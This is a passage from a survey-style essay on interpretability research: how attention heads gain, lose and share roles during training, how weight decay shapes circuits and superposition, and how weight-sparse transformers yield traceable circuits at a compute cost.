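This is good evidence that a simple circuit can keep its overall plan while its heads change. But the shares are coarse and could stay the same even if the heads began to carry out a step differently. Tigges and colleagues also scored each head only for known roles, so when a head's score fell, they couldn't tell what it was doing instead.

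### From induction to task information

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports heads that seem to switch from one known role to another. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to infer that the task is to name the capital. Certain heads write a vector, called a *function vector*, that represents the task. Adding this vector to another run can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

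To score a head, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer defined the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They compared this increase with the head's induction score, the share of its attention that goes to the correct token when random tokens repeat.

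In seven Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the best function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. By the end of training, the two groups hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, no head was in the top 2% on both scores.

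The heads may have changed function, with induction serving as an easily learned first version that a more effective mechanism later replaced. Or they may be polysemantic and do both, with induction scores that fell only because their attention now follows more kinds of pattern. Yin and Steinhardt lean toward the first explanation, noting that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still badly hurts a model's ability to learn a task from examples. But they ran that experiment on fully trained models, so it can't show what any one head did earlier. The low function-vector scores early in training are better evidence that the heads didn't do both all along, although a low score could also mean that later layers hadn't yet learned to use the vector.

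To tell whether a head has changed function or is polysemantic, researchers would have to test both functions in the same head at several checkpoints. They could block only the head's attention to tokens that follow a match and test whether the model gets worse at predicting repeated text. Separately, they could block only the head's function vector and test whether the model gets worse at inferring tasks. If the first intervention gradually stops hurting performance as the second starts to, the head has changed function. If both still hurt performance at the end of training, the head is polysemantic.

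Yin and Steinhardt propose testing whether induction has to come first by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something similar by removing most of the training signal for induction. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The model became 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random tokens. When they instead ignored the same number of tokens at random, copying hardly suffered.

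On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than copy, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, so they don't require full-strength induction, though the weak induction that remained may have helped. The result doesn't show whether individual heads change function in ordinary training, since they could do so without needing to.

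### More induction heads than the task needs

A role can move from one head to another without hurting performance if other heads can already fill it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found such spare heads in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. The model saw two labeled images and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. The labels were random each time, so it had to find the matching image and copy its label. The spare heads developed even though the researchers did not use dropout, a training method that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network.

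All eight heads in the second layer learned some induction. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. With only the strongest head active, the model was right 98% of the time, and the other seven together did about as well without it. An experimenter who removed one head at a time would have concluded that most of them did nothing.

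The researchers then trained the model again from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head switched on. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set, so the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need them. The connections between layers were also redundant. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The textbook circuit has one head of each kind and one connection between them, while this model had several of each, with many-to-many connections. These copies widen the gap between the trained circuit and the ideal, but they don't make any head polysemantic, because duplicating another head's work doesn't add an unrelated function.

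Larger models have spare induction heads as well. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that fixing the outputs of five known induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's gain from induction. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that includes those five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30. Most of the additional heads had almost no effect individually. In Pythia-160M, induction heads can also compensate for one another during training. Changes to the training data that weakened some of them strengthened others, according to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), whereas in the much smaller Pythia-14M the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

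### A sign flip in the indirect-object circuit

Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the indirect-object circuit only after all its types of head had appeared. Before that, the Pythia models go through a stage where they do worse than chance on the task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured how often the correct name had a higher logit than the other name. In Pythia-160M, it did about half the time at first, only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000, and nearly always by the end of training. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this dip in accuracy. Nine other training runs of models this size, with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, all showed the dip.

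The researchers traced the problem to the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced the residual stream at that position with the one from a prompt that has a third name there, such as "Alice". They then measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Stage of training | Original model | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 |
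| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 |

Replacing an activation with one from a prompt containing a different name helps early in training but does a lot of damage later. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect, so the effect comes from losing the original information rather than from gaining a different name.

Two groups of heads account for much of this sign flip. At step 2,000, one group copies the repeated name to the output. Replacing its output with an average from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. Changing the name that these heads read at the first "John" shifted their support to the new name, which is strong evidence that they copy names. In the finished model, head 9 in layer 8 counteracts this copying. It puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". That share of attention was less than 1%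 at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000.

Dahiya and Blondin then moved the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, closing 35% of the gap to the finished model's value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 40% in Pythia-1B. The suppressing head therefore gained an important function during training, though other components contributed to the recovery.

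Information about the second "John" can change from harmful to helpful without any head reversing what it does, because a later head can learn to use that information. The model also doesn't have to learn to detect the repetition during the dip. In *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same dip, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether the name was a repeat from the activations at the second mention. The same kind of classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so most of this accuracy didn't depend on the model's training. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression.

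### Two strategies that share heads

A head's role can also change while its own weights barely change. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer model to label images, but this time each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The model could find the matching image in the context and copy its label, as an induction head would. Or it could memorize each class's label and look for that label in the context, regardless of which image it was paired with. To see which strategy the model was using, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, so that induction would give the swapped label and memory would give the one from training.

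Induction appeared first, and the memory strategy later replaced it. Second-layer heads copied a label to the output under both strategies, but first-layer heads that had attended to the previous token later attended to their own position. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved much as it originally had at each checkpoint after the initial phase of training. When they fixed the embedding and the first layer at the weights from one checkpoint, the model's behavior stopped changing from that point on. The switch between strategies therefore came from the first layer.

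Induction and the memory strategy share the second layer, so learning one can help the model learn the other. On data that required induction, the model learned very slowly from scratch but quickly when given the second layer of a trained model that used the memory strategy. The strategies also compete for the first layer, and once the memory strategy had fully formed, induction no longer appeared.

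Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with four vectors. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared parts, $a$ for the part that only induction needs, and $d$ for the part that only the memory strategy needs. The loss is

$$\left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2,$$

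where asterisks mark the target values and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. A positive $\mu$ means that induction alone can't bring the loss to zero, and the last term penalizes having both strategies. In the simulation, $a$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. The model therefore learned $a$, $b$ and $c$ first, and $a$ later shrank back to zero as $d$ took over.

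If $\mu$ is zero, induction does as well as the memory strategy, and it should persist because it forms faster. To test this, the researchers made matching easier for the transformer by making the matching image in the context identical to the one it had to label. Induction then persisted.

### Drift in a component or relocation of a task

When a head loses its role, researchers have to keep tracking it to learn whether it has taken on a new one. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Xu compared the heads that passed an attention test for induction when the circuit first formed with those that passed at the end of training. In each model, only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. In OLMo-1B, the difference came entirely from heads that joined later, while in the other two models some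 of the strongest early heads also dropped out.

In Pythia, the heads that dropped out had become *attention sinks*, which put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing three of them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but had no noticeable effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. One of them no longer passed the test for induction, yet removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer. Finding the earlier occurrence seems to be part of how this model performs induction. The finished models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time on Xu's test, and each had one training run, so the exact numbers are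 less certain than the difference between the two outcomes.

Xu's experiments are good evidence of drift during training, because the same heads do something different later. The changes in the first layer of the image-labeling model and the new function of the suppressing head in Pythia are also good evidence. Tigges and colleagues show that some heads lose roles and others take them over, but not whether the heads that lost them gain new ones. For the heads that went from induction to function vectors, a change of function is likely but unproven.

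None of this evidence shows that heads become more polysemantic during training, and a head that becomes an attention sink may even end up with fewer functions. To measure a trend, researchers would have to count the functions of the same heads at successive checkpoints, for example by repeating Kissane and colleagues' inspection of GPT-2 small on a model whose intermediate checkpoints are available.

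## What weight decay removes and what it leaves

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. This removes some parts of a circuit that the algorithm doesn't need, but it leaves others and can even favor extra copies of a connection. Zhong and colleagues suspected that weight decay had reduced the role of the extra circles in their pizza network, but it had not removed them.

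### The update rule

Developers often train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write its rule as two steps. For a weight $\theta$, a learning rate $\gamma$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, they are (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero)

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t - \gamma\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t,$$

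where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square. The first step follows the gradient, and the second subtracts a fixed fraction of the weight.

If the gradient is zero, each update multiplies the weight by $1 - \gamma\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, the weight halves about every 700 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, a common default for language models, halving takes about 23,000 steps. A weight therefore persists only if the gradient keeps restoring it. It stops changing when the two steps cancel, which happens at

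$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}.$$

The fraction compares the average gradient with its typical size, so a weak gradient that always has the same sign can maintain a weight just as well as a strong one. Suppose a weight gets the same gradient on one step in 100 and none on the others. The average gradient is 1/100 of that value and the root mean square is 1/10 of it, so the fraction is about 0.1. At a decay strength of 0.1, this is enough to maintain a weight of 1. Substantial weights can therefore remain for a function the model rarely uses.

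Weight decay also acts on the parameters, not on the virtual weights between features. If useful connections keep restoring the directions that two components write and read, any interference weight between those directions stays too.

### Why weight decay can favor both many units and few

With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The equivalence isn't exact for AdamW, but the penalty still shows which arrangements of weights decay tends to favor.

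Suppose an output needs a total weight of 1 from $k$ identical units whose activations are fixed. A single weight of 1 has a squared penalty of 1. Dividing it equally among the units gives

$$k \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k},$$

so ten small connections cost a tenth as much as one large connection. In this case, weight decay favors spreading a function over more units.

The result changes if the weights into the units decay as well. Let a connection have strength $uv$, where $u$ is the weight into a unit and $v$ is the weight out of it. Since $(|u| - |v|)^2$ can't be negative,

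$$\frac{u^2 + v^2}{2} \geq |uv|,$$

with equality when the two weights have the same size. A connection of strength 4 costs 8.5 if the weights are 4 and 1, but only 4 if both are 2. Once the weights are balanced, the penalty is proportional to the strength of the connection, so dividing it among identical units no longer saves anything. When some units are more useful than others, a penalty of this kind pushes weak contributions all the way to zero and leaves fewer units.

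The weight decay penalty on $k$ separate copies of a chain of $\kappa$ weights is $k^{1-2/\kappa}$ times the penalty on a single copy. For example, eight copies of a chain of three weights have twice the penalty of one copy. This is only a rough guide because real circuits share weights, but it shows that weight decay can favor or discourage duplication depending on the number of weights in the path.

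Weight decay penalizes monosemantic and polysemantic neurons equally. Two separate neurons, each with an input and an output weight of 1, have a combined penalty of 2. One neuron that reads both features and writes both outputs, with two input weights and two output weights of 1, also has a penalty of 2. Weight decay alone therefore won't separate features that ended up in the same neuron by chance. Rotating the residual stream also leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favor any choice of coordinates there.

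### Low-rank attention

An attention head contains two products of weight matrices, $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied how weight decay affects these products. Among all pairs $A$ and $B$ with the same product $AB^T$, the smallest value of $(\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)/2$ is the product's *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. Penalizing this sum tends to set small singular values to zero, which lowers the product's rank.

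The researchers proved that every local minimum of the loss with the squared penalty is also a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear norm, among matrices of the rank the product allows. They also proved that if gradient descent takes very small steps and the weights stay bounded, the difference between the two losses shrinks exponentially. The pressure toward low rank can therefore begin long before training converges.

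The effect can be calculated exactly in a simplified linear network. Let the best unpenalized matrix have singular values $s_i$. If the network represents this matrix as a product of two factors, weight decay on both factors reduces each singular value to $s_i - \lambda$, or to zero if $s_i$ is smaller than $\lambda$. If the network uses a single matrix, weight decay divides every singular value by $1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 for the product, so its rank falls from 5 to 3. For the single matrix, they become about 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13, so its rank stays at 5.

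Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. A decay strength of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of both products compared with no decay. It also gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of prediction error, though the differences were small. With MLP decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at a strength of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

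The effect may be weaker in larger models. When Han and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters, the query-key and value-output products both stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay strength of 0.1. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but hardly changed the rank of the value-output product. In another family of models, the value-output product kept its rank up to a strength of 1.0 and then collapsed, and performance dropped significantly at the same point.

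Strong decay doesn't always make a model less capable. Among models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the lowest loss came at strengths between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did better on reasoning tasks after further training on them.

None of these experiments counted the functions of individual heads. A head with a lower-rank query-key product distinguishes fewer directions when computing its attention scores. It may have lost some functions, or its functions may now share the remaining directions.

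### The cleanup phase in modular addition

The clearest case of weight decay removing a leftover is the network that adds by combining angles. Networks trained on this task often show *grokking*, in which they fit their training examples early but fail on new ones until much later, when they suddenly generalize. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, with a decay strength of 1.

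They used the five frequencies of the finished network to follow two solutions at once. Removing these frequencies from the logits shows how well the network does on its training examples without the circular algorithm. Keeping only these frequencies shows how well the algorithm does on its own.

| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training examples without using the five frequencies |
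| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relies more and more on the five frequencies, but still fails on new examples |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized solution disappears, and the network suddenly generalizes |

So the circular algorithm was in place well before the network could answer new examples. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which badly hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. The sum of squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The embedding and output weights also became concentrated on fewer frequencies. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalize, and without any regularization they never did.

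In this network, weight decay brought the trained weights closer to the idealized implementation by removing a second solution to the same task, which the network no longer needed for any input. Even then, the removal was incomplete, since the embedding kept its nearly unused sixth frequency. Unlike that second solution, an unrelated function in a language model may still lower the loss on other text and so keep receiving a gradient.

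### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay removed the memorized solution but not the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this is because weight decay favors whichever circuit produces larger logits from the same total size of weights. They call this property *efficiency*.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. This requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. In a more efficient circuit, the same increase in weights raises the logits more, so the circuit can grow stronger before the added penalty outweighs the reduction in loss. The network can then lower its total loss, including the penalty, by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one.

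Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right on all examples and one that was right only on the training examples. Training adjusted the strength of each. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When it was less efficient, the simulation never generalized. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the simulation generalized without delay.

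How steeply the outputs grew with the weights determined whether the less efficient table disappeared or only weakened. The same dependence appears in the calculation for chains, where a single weight favors spreading and a long chain favors concentration.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs extra weight for each new example, while a general circuit doesn't. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples. To test this, the researchers trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the circular algorithm did not.

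They then took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on other examples fell to nearly zero. The final accuracy was the same at every weight decay strength they tried, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. In separate runs of 200 networks near the critical size, a few ended up with a mixture of the two solutions, including one with 83% accuracy.

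Whether weight decay pushes a network toward the algorithm a programmer would write therefore depends on the amount of training data. With enough data, it removes the memorized answers and keeps the algorithm, but with too little, it can do the reverse.

Varma and colleagues point out that a language model has many circuits of widely varying efficiency, and that limited dimensions and interference also affect it. Their evidence comes mainly from modular addition and similar tasks, where the general and memorizing circuits are clearly separate.

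### Generalization without weight decay

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents competition between circuits as an explanation of grokking. But some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

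*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found another reason why weight decay had seemed necessary. After fitting its training data, a network can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its logits by a growing factor, without changing its predictions. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, once the correct logit is about 16 higher than the others, the other terms in the softmax are too small to change the sum. The loss then rounds to exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer disappears, and learning stops.

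The researchers replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks with two hidden layers then learned modular addition without weight decay, where they had previously stayed at chance on new examples. Their weights grew substantially as they generalized, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of each gradient that only scales the existing weights, and the networks generalized without the long delay.

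These results are strong evidence that weight decay isn't necessary for generalization, and that some of its benefit comes from limiting the size of the logits. They don't rule out the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed. A network that is accurate on new examples may also still contain its memorized solution, because the general algorithm may have grown strong enough to outweigh it.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay in a simplified model. Regularization can change the length of the delay or prevent that model from reaching a chosen accuracy.

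Too much decay can also stop a network from learning the algorithm. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10. The share that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The best strength depends heavily on the architecture and the optimizer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), it was 5,000 times higher for a transformer trained with AdamW than for a simpler network trained with SGD.

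### Heads that divide up a task

Attention heads can also develop a division of labor without weight decay. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a model with one attention layer and two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Early in training, the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head copied only its own separate ranges.

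The researchers measured the model's complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. The coefficient fell as the heads divided the numbers among themselves, so by this measure the new arrangement was simpler. Weight decay didn't cause the division, because it also appeared when they trained the model without weight decay, although it was weaker and the circuits were noisier.

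The training data strongly affected which arrangement developed. When the researchers used lists with smaller and more uniform gaps between neighboring numbers, the range covered by one head gradually shrank. That head then began to suppress the numbers the other head copied. Removing the suppressing head slightly increased the loss but didn't change accuracy. On even more uniform lists, one head's weights became orders of magnitude smaller than the other's. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which can switch off a head that is hardly needed for the task, but they didn't test how the outcome depends on the decay strength.

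One of Urdshals and Urdshals's models also shows why low rank is a poor measure of a clean circuit. In a version without layer normalization, weight decay greatly reduced the rank of the attention circuits while accuracy was still only 20%. The local learning coefficient began to fall only later, when the heads split the numbers between them. They studied a very small model and tested only three random seeds for the basic version, but one counterexample is enough to show that this kind of specialization doesn't require weight decay.

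### Weight decay as a control on superposition

If features share dimensions because sharing lowers the loss, strong weight decay might reduce the sharing but make the model worse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this in a version of the toy model that compresses and reconstructs features. The main experiments compressed 1,000 features, which occurred at different frequencies, into between 10 and 100 dimensions.

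The strength of weight decay ranged from −1 to 1 across the trained models. At positive values, weight decay shrank the vectors that represent the features. At negative values, it pulled the length of each vector toward 1, so the model tended to store every feature. In most of the models, a feature's vector had a length close to either 0 or 1, which made the stored features easy to count.

With strong positive weight decay, the model stored little more than the most frequent features, about as many as it had dimensions. With small or negative decay, it stored nearly all of them in overlapping directions. Among models with the same number of dimensions, those with more superposition had a lower loss. The toy models with cleaner representations were therefore clearly less capable, because they represented fewer features.

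The linear penalty on products helps explain why the rare features disappear instead of just becoming weaker. The toy model uses the same vector to write a feature and to read it, so the squared length of that vector is the feature's virtual weight to its own output. If storing a feature helps too little to offset the penalty on this weight, the total loss is lowest when the weight is zero.

The amount of superposition also changed how much the model gained from extra dimensions. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the loss came mainly from features the model hadn't stored, so the gain depended on how common those features were.

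Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions in the output matrix overlapped. All four families showed strong superposition, even though developers had not trained them with negative weight decay. They suggest that language models might improve if training encouraged more superposition, but they didn't test this. Their study is good evidence that weight decay can control superposition in a toy model, but much weaker evidence about what stronger decay would do to features in the middle layers of a language model.

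### Steady rotation of the weights

Weight decay also affects how quickly a neuron's weights change direction during training. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) studied this rotation in *Rotational Equilibrium* by treating training as a random walk in which gradient noise dominates each update.

Random steps are at right angles to the existing weight vector on average, so they tend to make it longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. For a vector of $C$ weights trained with AdamW, each step adds about $\gamma^2 C$ to the squared length and removes about $2\gamma\lambda$ times the squared length. The two effects balance at a length of

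$$\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma C}{2\lambda}}.$$

The vector then keeps turning although its length stays about the same, a state the researchers call *rotational equilibrium*. The average angle per step, in radians, is

$$\sqrt{2\gamma\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of the old gradient average that AdamW keeps at each step. With $\gamma = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step. In a pure random walk, its cosine similarity with its starting direction would fall to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps.

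The direction of a neuron's weight vector determines which patterns the neuron responds to, so continual turning could in principle change its function. But gradients in a real network aren't pure noise. If a direction is useful, they can keep pulling the vector back toward it, so the vector turns a little at every step without going far. Kosson and colleagues found that their formulas predicted update sizes well in real networks, but didn't track what individual neurons responded to.

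The neurons that Wilam followed in a code model kept changing until the end of training, and rotational equilibrium is one possible cause. Testing this would require training the same model with different decay strengths and comparing how quickly its neurons change functions. There is no direct evidence yet that this rotation changes what a component does or makes components more polysemantic.

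## Training with sparse weights and what it costs

Weight decay rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so a neuron in a trained network usually stays connected to nearly everything around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 could be nonzero. The researchers wanted each neuron to have so few connections that a person could trace them all.

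### Holding most weights at zero

The models are small transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. In each training step, AdamW updates all the weights. The training code then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero still receives gradients, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

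Gao and colleagues gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during the first half of training, because the models learned much better this way. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They kept one table dense, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone. Its meaning is simple, and without it the sparse weights would have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

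The rule removes most interference weights directly. In an ordinary transformer, two neurons in different layers nearly always have a nonzero virtual weight between them. If one neuron instead writes to four of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates and a later one reads from four, all picked at random, there is about a 0.8% chance that they share a coordinate. If they share none, the virtual weight is exactly zero. The rule also gives the residual stream preferred coordinates, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with nonzero weights.

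### Pruning out a circuit

To measure how simple the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. Each part is made up of nodes, which are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single query, key or value dimension of a head, or a single coordinate where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

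1. Give every node a switch that has the same setting for all texts and positions. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data.
2. Leave the model's weights alone and train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of active nodes. A switch is either on or off and so has no useful gradient, but a smooth approximation supplies one.
3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.
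4. Count the edges between these nodes, and take the geometric mean over all the tasks.

Measuring circuit size by counting edges favors sparse models. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between the remaining nodes counts as an edge, whether or not it matters. A sparse model with the same number of nodes would therefore have a smaller circuit by this measure.

### The circuit for closing a quotation mark

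A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another distinguishes the two kinds, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
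3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

This is close to what a programmer would write. The researchers checked the constant query by fixing it across all their training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

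But the components still do more than this task requires. The two neurons, the query-key dimension and the value dimension have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. For example, one coordinate is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Other nodes also respond to other things. Only 32 edges remain, so a researcher could realistically check what else these components do.

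In a harder task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error. The successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's small size, because it concerns inputs that the researchers did not use to find the circuit. However, the six main dimensions in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 edges.

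### Three meanings of "no capability cost"

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only a circuit's nodes sharply reduced performance on the task.

Whether the sparse model with smaller circuits is less capable depends on which dense model it is compared with. "No capability cost" could mean that a sparse model reaches the same loss as a dense model of equal size, or as one trained with equal compute. It could also mean only that some sparse model reaches that loss, regardless of its size or how much compute it uses.

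With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and also made the circuits smaller. A wider model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights, and fewer of them for each neuron.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion other operations per second. The current training method also calculates gradients for all the weights, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the extra compute but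 not to eliminate it, because even specialized hardware would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

Given enough size and compute, sparse models matched the losses of small dense models in the range tested and still had smaller circuits. But the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't solve the problem. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed unstable training and scaling as the method's main limitations.

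Sparse weights may also reduce accuracy more when the training data is more varied. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. A model with 75% of its weights at zero did well when all the proofs had similar formats. Adding more formats to the training data lowered accuracy in general, and especially in this sparse model.

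Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, which would leave the dense model's capability intact. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

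### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

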